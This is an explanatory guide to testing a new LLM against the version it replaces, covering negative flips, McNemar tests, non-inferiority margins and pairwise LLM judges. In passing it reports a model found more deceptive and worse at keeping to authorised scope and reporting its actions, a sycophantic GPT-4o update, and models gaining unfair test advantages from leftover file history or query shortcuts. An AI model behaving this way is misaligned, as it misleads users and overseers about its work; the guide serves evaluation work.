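# Testing a new AI model against the one it replaces, with an LLM judge and human spot-checks

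## The release comparison and its parts

A release comparison is a test that the makers of an AI system run before they replace the version in use, the *incumbent*, with a new one, the *candidate*. They give both versions the same prompts, compare the answers, and use the result to decide whether to release the candidate. The systems covered here run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write an answer to whatever prompt a user types.

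The makers want to know whether the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent for the people who use it. Judging the candidate on its own can't answer this, because a model that writes competent answers can still be worse than the one people already rely on, and a mediocre model can be a sensible release if the incumbent is worse.

Reports of real releases often mix absolute and relative measures. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported the absolute finding that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave a relative finding, that the model was more prone to deception than previous models. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':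 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported more specifically that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which concerned keeping to the authorised scope of a task and reporting the actions it took.

Absolute grades can be too coarse to separate two versions. *Your mental model for AI testing*, a Chrome for Developers course for web programmers, compares two mottos for a friendly cafe, "Come get coffee." and "Your morning smile in a cup." Both pass when a judge grades them one at a time, and the judge picks the second as friendlier only when it sees them together.

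Even when a new model's average accuracy is higher, some of its individual answers can be worse than the old model's, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds for updates within several model families. Many developers still treat an upgrade as "drop-in", changing the model's name in their software and assuming that whatever the old model did well will carry over. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which compares how well successive models judge whether a document is relevant to a search query, calls that assumption "fundamentally flawed".

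### What sets off a comparison

The obvious time to run a release comparison is when there is a new model. *ReCatcher* (2025), a method for testing models that write computer code, covers three kinds of new model: a new release in the same family, a model after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), and a merger of existing models into one. In each case, the developers are looking for a *regression*, something the old model did well that the new one does worse.

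Many regressions occur without a new model, though. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025), in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, describe the testing of Dash, Dropbox's workplace search assistant. One of their biggest surprises was how many regressions came from editing prompts. Changing a single word in an instruction could badly damage the assistant's citation accuracy.

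Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of user complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding tool, and all three were changes to the software around the model:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, meaning how long the model works on a problem before answering, to cut long delays. Its own tests had shown slightly weaker results and much faster ones. Users preferred the stronger results, and the company reversed the change on April 7.
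- On March 26 it shipped a change to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. A bug then discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, and the tool became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 it added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every user's message. Several weeks of testing had turned up no regression. A broader set of tests, which the company ran after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and it withdrew the instruction on April 20.

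The developers tested the length limit before release, but their tests did not cover what the change damaged. With the reasoning-effort change, the tests showed the loss, and the company misjudged how much users would mind.

Sometimes the organisation that runs a system does not choose the change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that companies renting out models over the internet alter the models, safety policies and serving equipment without changing the address that the customer's software calls. They cite an earlier measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In their own small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next. They read this as a hint of a silent change, but the evidence is weak because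 they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another. A customer whose supplier changes the model may be unable to run the old one, and will need stored answers from before the change, labelled with the model's name and the date.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, adds that document updates are an easily overlooked source of change. Many assistants look up documents before they answer, so their answers can shift after an update even when the code, prompt and model stay the same.

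### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an assistant answers questions about welfare benefits, such as whether a part-time job will reduce someone's housing support, which papers to send with a claim, or how long they have to appeal. Its developers have built a new version to replace the current one, the incumbent. Before releasing it, they run both versions on the same 2,300 prompts, which gives them 2,300 pairs of answers to compare.

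Some of those prompts have one right answer, such as the number of days allowed for an appeal, but many do not. If someone who has lost a job asks what to do next, two answers could both be accurate while one leaves out a benefit the person could have claimed. Such mistakes cost people money, which makes the assistant a *people-impacting system*, meaning its output can affect someone's rights, safety, health, money or access to services.

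### The parts in the order of their use

The work starts with the prompts, which together with their tests and scoring rules form the *evaluation suite*, a fixed collection that the developers run before each release. It is fixed because any difference in results should come only from the two versions. For their prompts, Kulkarni and colleagues began with public question sets, added anonymised queries from Dropbox employees who were using Dash, and had LLMs write more questions about the kinds of files that people share most.

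Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early on, when each change has a large effect. A mature product, such as a benefits assistant already in daily use, needs more tasks because the differences between versions are smaller. The guide also warns against one-sided test suites. To test whether its chatbot searched the web when it should, Anthropic needed both questions that required a search and questions that didn't. Without the second kind, the test would have rewarded a model that searched for everything. The benefits suite likewise needs some questions that the assistant should decline. Zhou gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for clinical research software for a diagnosis. Even a correct answer would be outside the product's purpose.

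Both versions then answer every prompt, in conditions as close as possible to real use. Each run should start without any files or history from earlier runs, because Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the file history from previous attempts. Answers also vary from one run to the next, so Chishti and colleagues ran each of their 25 prompts three to five times.

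*Automatic checks*, the next part, are ordinary code for testing anything with a definite answer, such as whether the appeal deadline is correct, whether the reply cites a source, or whether other software can read the output's format. They are cheap to run, fast, and give the same result every time, but they can reject a correct answer over a trivial difference. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test, partly because the grading code expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. After Anthropic's staff fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

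Exact checks are of little use for advice, because good advice can take many forms. Older automatic measures instead count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Kulkarni and colleagues tried several and found that some answers scored high even though they failed to cite their source. Other answers scored well on a measure of similar meaning but contained invented file names.

Open-ended answers therefore go to an *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses other models' answers. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging AI with AI*, a primer from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), lists model upgrades as a good use for this format. Another advantage is that people can follow nearly the same instructions as the judge. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the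 candidate, and anyone who reports one should say how they counted ties.

A judge can grade 2,300 pairs quickly, but its mistakes follow a pattern. In a test at LSEG, a judge and an expert each graded the same 100 chatbot replies for relevance on a three-point scale. The judge matched the expert on 27 of the 30 replies the expert marked irrelevant and 44 of the 53 marked highly relevant, but only 9 of the 17 in between. The sample is small and relies on a single expert, but errors concentrated in one kind of answer do not cancel out as the suite grows. Some known biases, such as a preference for text from the judge's own model, could skew a whole comparison towards one version.

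So people judge some of the same pairs, called the *spot-check sample*. This shows how closely the judge's verdicts match those of people who know the subject, and it ensures that people read some of the answers themselves. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* retells a case from Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, who was testing models on data analysis. A newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points. Before passing the result on, he read the transcripts and found that the newer model habitually added a clause to its database queries that capped the number of rows returned, which cast doubt on the apparent lead.

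If people judged everything, an adviser who knows the benefit rules would have to read 4,600 answers and repeat the work after the next edit to the prompt. LSEG reports the same problem with financial experts, whose time is already short. Engineers at Dropbox reviewed 5–10% of the regression suite by hand for each release.

The last part is the *release gate*, the written rule that turns all these results into a decision to release, hold or investigate. In Dropbox's version, a missing citation blocks a change, as does breaching a numerical limit, such as a response time of five seconds or less for 95% of requests. Scores for tone and narrative quality don't block a change, but staff track them on a dashboard. Chishti and colleagues would set a separate threshold for each category of risk, so that a gain in one cannot mask a loss in another. In their illustration, a coding assistant must pass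 more than 95% of its database tests, with perfect formatting and no security violations. They concede that they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, with no statistical basis, and how to set them properly is still an open problem.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Developers do a good deal of other testing around a release, and it is easy to take the results of one kind for another.

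Public benchmarks are shared question sets on which anyone can score a model. They help in choosing which models to try, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular assistant will keep giving correct appeal deadlines in the format its users expect. The supplier who publishes the scores cannot know what those users need.

In red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. Because they look for the worst cases, the number of failures they find doesn't show how often an ordinary user will meet one. Evaluators can still add those failures to the evaluation suite. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra (a safety report that accompanies the model) describes regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

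A live A/B test gives the candidate to some real users while the rest keep the incumbent. It too compares the two models, and it shows what people do in practice. But it can take days or weeks, it exposes users to a version that may be worse, and its result depends on what the company measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and fed their anger was released in April 2025. The tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it within three days.

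Monitoring starts after release, when staff or software examine live traffic. It covers questions that nobody thought to put in the suite, but users encounter any problems first. It is also a poor way to compare versions, because the incumbent is no longer answering the same questions. Anthropic had this difficulty with complaints about Claude Code, which were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

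Monitoring does supply new test material. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* advises that the team responsible for each incident in live use should write a test for it, which then stays in the suite. If the benefits assistant gave a claimant the wrong appeal deadline, the claimant's question would join the prompts for the next release. The suite can change between comparisons, but within each comparison the developers have to run both versions on the same edition.

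## What counts as a regression

A candidate can be worse than the incumbent in three ways. Its average score can be lower. It can get particular questions wrong that the incumbent got right, even if its average is higher. It can also do worse on one task, or for one group of users, while doing better everywhere else. If a new benefits assistant gives a claimant the wrong appeal deadline where the old one gave the right one, its better answers about housing support don't help that claimant.

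### Negative flips

Suppose code can check the answers to 1,000 of the benefits questions, and the incumbent gets 800 right. The table shows how two candidates might do. All figures are invented.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 770 | 740 |
| Incumbent right, candidate wrong | 30 | 60 |
| Incumbent wrong, candidate right | 70 | 40 |
| Both versions wrong | 130 | 160 |
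| Candidate's accuracy | 84% | 78% |

Candidate A raises accuracy by 4 points, from 80% to 84%, but it also breaks 30 answers that worked before. Each of those is a *negative flip*, an item the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the share of the incumbent's right answers that the candidate loses:

Pr(candidate wrong | incumbent right)

The vertical bar means "given that". Candidate A's rate is 30 out of 800 (3.75%), and Candidate B's is 60 out of 800 (7.5%).

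The measure comes from research on image recognition. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language tasks. In one of the paper's tests, models had to recognise when two questions meant the same thing. Moving to a larger model raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the items went from right to wrong. Just retraining the old model from a different random starting point turned 2.32% of them from right to wrong.

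Xie and colleagues divided by all the items in the test, which would make Candidate A's rate 3%. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) did the same in their paper on *MUSCLE*, a method for making new models more compatible with old ones. Anyone comparing published rates has to check which denominator the researchers used, because the two denominators can give very different rates when the old model was weak.

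Jia Sheng and Yiwei Lu use the conditional rate in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They tested five updates within model families on six benchmarks. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. Across the five, average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but negative flips occurred in all 30, at rates from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest rate came from an update of Mistral's 7B model on a mathematics test, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved. The models were small and each answered every question only once, so some of the flips may be due to chance.

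Flips matter because people learn what a system is good at. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that when an update breaks a familiar use, users are left with a wrong idea of what they can rely on. They would even count a change from one wrong answer to another, since users may have found ways to work around the old mistake.

But a rule against any flips would be unworkable, because none of those 30 comparisons would have met it. Candidate A fixes 70 answers and breaks 30. Whether that is acceptable depends on which answers it breaks, since a wrong office address is a nuisance but a wrong appeal deadline can make someone lose a claim.

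The rate also depends on what counts as right. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied the search step in systems that look up documents before answering. They replaced keyword search with each of three newer methods, and each found relevant passages for more questions overall. On a set of finance questions, one newer method succeeded on 184 where keyword search had failed, but failed on 28 of the 306 where keyword search had succeeded.

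They then tried a stricter definition of success on questions that need facts from several passages. The same replacement lost 2.2% of the old successes when one relevant passage in the top ten was enough, and 13.7% when the search had to find all the relevant passages. A benefits question often needs both the eligibility rule and the current payment rate, so a tester using the lenient definition could miss many answers that an upgrade had spoiled.

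When a request for advice has no single right answer, regressions need a different measure. Echterhoff and colleagues score each version's answer against a reference text, count the items on which the new version scores lower, and report the average size of the drop. With an LLM judge, the nearest equivalent to a lower score is a pair in which the judge prefers the old model's answer.

### Losses in one task or group

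If most of Candidate A's 30 lost answers concern disability benefits, disabled claimants get a worse assistant even though overall accuracy rose 4 points.

Real updates can raise a model's overall score while making it worse in some subjects. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. The newer models scored higher overall, by 1.6 and 2.8 points respectively. But in physics, Llama 3.1 improved on only about two questions for every three on which it got worse, and in law, Qwen 3 improved on four for every five. The two families got worse in different subjects, so a developer could not have used one update to predict where the other would regress.

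Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) point out in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that a group's average can also stay level while some of its answers get worse and others improve. Checking each group's score therefore doesn't replace counting flips.

Developers need to choose the groups before they see the results, because if they look through enough groups afterwards, some will show a drop by chance.

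### Real losses and chance

Candidate B scores 2 points below the incumbent. Before the developers hold it back, they need to know whether luck could explain the drop. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 100 flips would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of 60 or more losses would be about 0.028.

That figure is the p-value of the *exact one-sided McNemar test*, a variant of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. "Exact" means that the p-value is calculated directly from the coin-toss probabilities, without approximation, and "one-sided" means that the test checks only for losses. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, so Candidate B's loss would qualify.

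The test leaves out the 900 questions on which the versions agree. Each of these adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't show which version is better. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving these questions out does not change the strength of the evidence. Over all 1,000 questions, Candidate B's loss is 2 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 1 point. Over the 100 flips alone, the loss is 20 points with a standard error of 10, so it is two standard errors in both cases.

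Much of the uncertainty in a model's score comes from which questions happen to be in the test. When both versions answer the same questions, most of that uncertainty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Treating the scores as if they came from different sets of questions counts it twice instead. This mistake is easy to make with a widely used evaluation program, which reports a separate standard error for each model. For scores of 80% and 78%, it would give a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.14, so a real loss would look like luck. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, at the accuracies and flip rates typical of their models, the mistake overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

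The p-value depends on the number of flips as well as the size of the net loss. Candidate B's net loss of 20 answers would have a p-value of about one in a million if it had lost 20 and gained none, but about 0.14 if it had lost 160 and gained 140. To work out how many questions they need, developers therefore have to estimate how often the two versions will disagree, as well as decide what size of loss they want to detect.

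Kübler and colleagues at Amazon developed their method for models that engineers have altered to run faster or more cheaply, for example by storing numbers at lower precision. They compared altered versions of Llama and Mistral models with the originals on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.79 points lower than the original, with a p-value of about 0.00002. They also detected a loss of only 0.3 points in a version of the larger Llama 3.3.

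The evidence for the smaller loss, 0.3 points, is weaker. They ran three tests on each model and flagged the model if any p-value fell below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. For this loss, the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The comparison also used about 20,000 questions. On a suite of 1,000, a 0.3-point loss is three questions, too few to distinguish from chance at the flip rates they saw.

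The three tests differ in how they treat losses in a single task. One pools all the flips, another uses the largest drop on any one benchmark, corrected for the number of benchmarks searched, and the third combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. One altered Llama model had lost 0.11 points overall. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the largest-drop test gave 0.014, which suggests that the loss was concentrated in one benchmark.

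Some scores flip even when the model hasn't changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model again with the same command, 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the software, the number of chips or the type of chip flipped up to 2.8%. None of these changes significantly reduced accuracy. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order can produce small differences that change an answer.

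A high flip rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has got worse overall. Two altered versions of the small Llama model had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, counting flips in both directions, but only the second had lost accuracy. Average accuracy falls only when losses outnumber gains. Each broken answer still affects individual users, so it helps to know how many would have broken without a model change. Developers can measure this by running the old model twice and comparing the results. Irankhah and Arif did a similar check by slightly adjusting the settings of the old keyword search. On one question set, this broke 20 to 23 of its 1,600 successes, while the new methods broke 63 to 97.

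Repeated runs help separate lasting changes on individual questions from noise. Cacioli asked each model every question ten times, then applied a measure that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. The measure is the change in a question's success rate divided by the standard error of that change. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

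Qwen reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably got worse on 254. On half of these questions, the share of right answers changed by at least 90 percentage points. The improvements and declines mostly cancelled out, leaving an average gain of 2.8 points.

Cacioli also checked how well a single run would have detected changes in the Llama pair. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those had not reliably changed. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A model whose success rate on a question falls from nine in ten to six in ten will often still pass on a single try. Three runs per question were enough to estimate success rates fairly reliably, at least with these models. The study covers only two pairs of small models, and on more than half of the questions both versions were either always right or always wrong.

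#### Which questions to keep

Since only flips help show which version is better, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original Llama model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with a little randomness in its answers. The result never changed on 5,604 of them. Dropping those nearly halved the number of questions and kept 86% of the flips in one altered version and 89% in another.

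This makes sense for altered copies of one model, which is what they tested. It is riskier with a new model, which may fail at things the old one never got wrong. Among the questions on which success rates could change, Cacioli found 187 that Llama 3 got right at least eight times in ten. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 of them, partly because a score near the top has little room to rise. Even so, a benefits team that dropped every question the old model always answers correctly would stop testing the answers that claimants have most reason to trust.

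A trimmed suite also exaggerates a loss in accuracy, because the same number of broken answers is a larger share of fewer questions. Developers still need the full suite to report accuracy or to set a limit on how far it may fall.

Predicting which answers an update will break would be more useful. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two versions rated the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked well for every task and update.

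They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Of the three cases they report, only one produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, and they had picked the risk signals after seeing the results. For now, developers have to run both versions and compare the answers.

### Non-inferiority

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a candidate is safe. Suppose the developers had tested Candidate B on only 100 questions, and it had lost 6 and gained 4. The loss is still 2 points, but the p-value is now 0.38, because a 6-to-4 split in 10 flips could easily happen by chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 4, so the developers haven't ruled out a serious loss.

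To rule out a regression, testers need a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss against the incumbent that the release rule will accept, fixed in advance. The candidate passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. This reverses the burden of proof. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and testers need enough evidence to reject that assumption.

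With all 1,000 questions, Candidate B's interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to almost no loss. The candidate would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3. At the 5-point margin, it would be significantly worse than the incumbent, because the interval excludes zero, and still non-inferior, because the interval also excludes a loss of 5 points.

A test can fail to detect unacceptable harm even when the harm is there. Zhang and colleagues consider a candidate whose true loss is 0.20, when the accepted loss is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases any candidate unless the data show unacceptable harm would release this one about 56% of the time. A non-inferiority rule, which requires the data to show that the loss is within the accepted limit, would release it less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first rule, a smaller or noisier test makes this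 candidate more likely to be released.

Checking many groups can make this worse. The usual correction for multiple comparisons requires stronger evidence before declaring harm in any group, so a harmful candidate is more likely to be released. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, one of 32 groups lost 0.022, slightly more than the accepted 0.020. The no-detected-harm rule released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. Many developers would not mind such a small excess much, so the earlier case is more worrying.

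The stricter rule needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on small models that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples per digit and an accepted loss of 3 points. No candidate passed, even after further training raised average accuracy. The benefits developers could face the same problem with a group that has only a few dozen questions in the suite.

Margins are well established in drug trials, where a company may need to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) bases the margin on how much loss patients would accept. It strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial, because it is hard to show that the results did not influence the change.

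Margins in model testing often have less justification. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a comparison of compressed coding models, accepts a loss of 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 tasks. Its verdicts hold across a narrow range of margins, from 2.6 to 3.1 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points and notes that its paired comparisons could not support a smaller margin.

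The European guideline warns against basing the margin on what the trial can achieve. If a study is too small to rule out a loss that matters, the researchers should say so. For the benefits assistant, this means deciding how many extra wrong deadlines are tolerable before checking how many the test suite can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* likewise advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than having someone review it.

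Even a well-chosen margin can let quality slip over time. If five releases in a row each lose 2 points, the assistant ends up 10 points worse, even though each release stayed within a 3-point margin of the version before it. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each release with a fixed reference version, or setting a limit on the total loss.

According to the same guideline, a trial that is poor at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. An evaluation suite full of questions that almost any model gets right has the same weakness.

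### Losses outside the suite

A test suite can catch regressions only in what it covers. In April 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt after the change passed its pre-release tests. Staff later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and found that the limit had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

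The company has not published the number of questions or flips, so outsiders can't apply McNemar's test, but luck is a less likely explanation because two models had a similar drop. The weeks of clean results showed only that nobody had found a loss. A formal non-inferiority test on the original suite might have passed too, because it would not have covered tasks outside that suite.

The bug that made Claude Code forgetful was even harder to catch. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it went undetected in code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. Starting every test run from a clean state helps make a comparison fair, but a suite of only fresh, short sessions would never trigger a fault like this.

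Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the systems that serve Claude made some answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so even if all of those answers had been bad, the average score would have fallen by less than one point out of 100.

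Anthropic's routing fault harmed some users much more than others. It grew until, in the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and some had this happen repeatedly because their later messages tended to go there too. The company's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

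After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that customers use. After the 2026 complaints, it added a broad suite of evaluations for each model whenever the Claude Code system prompt changes, and a more gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

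## Running the pairwise comparison

The developers of the invented benefits assistant now need an LLM judge to compare the 2,300 pairs of answers. Using LLMs as judges spread after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. They warned that a judge can favour an answer because of its position, its length, or the fact that the judge's own model wrote it. Newer judges still have these biases, to very different degrees, and much of the procedure is designed to keep them from affecting the result.

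### Collecting the verdicts

The developers draw their prompts from claimants' real questions and from past failures. If the past failures are all questions that the incumbent got wrong, the candidate starts with an advantage, because nobody has looked for the questions that the candidate gets wrong. Reporting the win rate on the past failures separately makes this advantage visible.

Next, the developers record each version's model, system prompt, tools and settings, and don't change them until the comparison is over. Both versions should also search the same copy of the benefit rules, or the candidate could win just because its documents are newer.

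Each version then answers every prompt. If answers vary from run to run, the developers can collect several from each version, judge them in pairs, and average the results for that prompt. Counting repeated answers as separate prompts would make the result look more certain than it is. In the invented example, each version answers each prompt once.

Before passing the answers to the judge, the developers remove anything that shows which version wrote them, such as a model name. They also give the judge a rubric, a short account of what makes one answer better than another. For the benefits assistant, the instruction might read:

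> Below are a claimant's question, the official rule that applies, and two answers. Decide which answer would help the claimant more. First check that the amounts, deadlines and conditions in each answer match the rule. Then check whether either answer leaves out a step or benefit the claimant needs to know about. Do not favor an answer just for being longer or for its position. Explain your choice in two sentences, then write "1", "2" or "tie".

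The judge is given the official rule because, according to research that LSEG cites, judges agree with people more often when they have a reference answer. LSEG also recommends asking the judge for reasons, which make an odd verdict easier to investigate. The remarks about length and order may help, but the developers still have to test whether length or order affects its verdicts.

A rubric may change fewer verdicts than expected. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers. Rankings made with and without a five-part rubric agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time. However, the disagreements were mostly between answers of similar quality, and comparing an existing assistant with its update is likely to produce many such pairs.

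The judge compares every pair twice, once with the candidate's answer first and once with the incumbent's first, for a total of 4,600 verdicts. A version wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times, and every other result counts as a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) splits these other cases into pairs where the verdict reverses, pairs that the judge calls equal both times, and pairs that it calls equal only once. The split is worth reporting because a reversal means that the order affected the verdict, while two "equal" verdicts suggest that the answers are about equally good.

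Verdicts can also vary when the order stays the same. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026), a study of a system that writes supportive replies to people in distress, ran each comparison three times in each order.

Software defaults can cause problems too. LOTUS's *Pairwise judge* documents a Python tool that runs pairwise comparisons in only one order unless the user asks for both. When the tool can't interpret the judge's reply, it gives the win to the first system by default. If that system is the candidate, every garbled reply counts in the candidate's favour. It is safer to log such replies as failures and rerun the comparisons.

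The judge has to stay the same from one release to the next. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a test of 21 judges, warns that suppliers sometimes change hosted models without notice. Developers should use a dated version of the judge where the supplier offers one, keep the instruction unchanged, and set the temperature (how random the model's output is) to zero.

A win rate means little without the name of the judge. In one comparison by Han and colleagues, the same system won 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 83% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 86% with GLM 4.5 Air. If a supplier retires the judge, the developers can run the replacement judge on stored answers from the last release and see how much the win rate changes.

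### Counting wins and ties

In the invented comparison, 300 of the 2,300 pairs are ties or get a different verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. Of the other 2,000, the judge prefers the candidate in 1,120 and the incumbent in 880. Let W be the candidate's wins, L its losses and T the ties. There are two common ways to calculate the win rate.

With ties dropped:

W / (W + L) = 1,120 / 2,000 = 56.0%

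With ties counted as half a win:

(W + T/2) / (W + L + T) = 1,270 / 2,300 = 55.2%

The 95% interval is about 53.8% to 58.2% for the first figure and 53.3% to 57.1% for the second. Both intervals exclude 50%, so the candidate's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were sampled, though judge bias could still explain it.

The two figures are close because there are few ties. If 2,000 of the pairs had been ties and the candidate had won 168 of the other 300, its win rate would still be 56.0% with ties dropped, but only 50.8% with each tie counted as half a win. The first figure would suggest a clear improvement even though the judge had scored most questions as ties.

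Some people divide the new model's wins by all the pairs, including ties. Here that gives 48.7%, which looks like a defeat even though the incumbent won only 38.3%. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately, as Han and colleagues do, lets readers calculate whichever figure they want.

### Position bias

A judge with position bias favours whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. This may be partly due to how language models process text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cites earlier findings that models make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a long input and give extra weight to earlier positions. These findings don't explain why some judges favour the first answer and others the second.

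The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. In the same paper, four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries and had to pick a winner every time. Their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The sixteen judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency flipped less often, with a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder benchmark. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot replies containing advertisements, and their flip rates averaged 31%, with a low of 24%. The invented judge changes at most 13% of its verdicts, which is fairly steady by these standards.

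A second measure shows how strongly a judge leans towards one position. When every pair is judged in both orders, each position should win half the time, so Norman and colleagues report how far the first position's share of wins is from 0.5. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time.

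Repeating a comparison in the same order will not expose position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same result every time. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges but was among the most repeatable, with a test–retest score of 0.992 out of 1.

Developers also can't rely on a score from someone else's test. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned only slightly, by 0.041, in the test by Norman and colleagues. But on a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and in 794 of them that was the second position. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed almost no lean on those summaries. A benefits team therefore has to measure its judge on benefits answers.

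In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges compared texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students. Most of the position bias appeared on texts that the teachers had ranked close together. Two versions of one assistant often give nearly the same advice, so a release comparison may contain many close pairs.

Judging each pair in both orders corrects for a judge's bias toward the first or second answer. If a judge always chose the first answer, its verdict would reverse when the order did, so every pair would count as a tie and neither version would benefit. Showing each pair once in a random order would also balance the bias on average, but the developers would not know which verdicts depended on the order.

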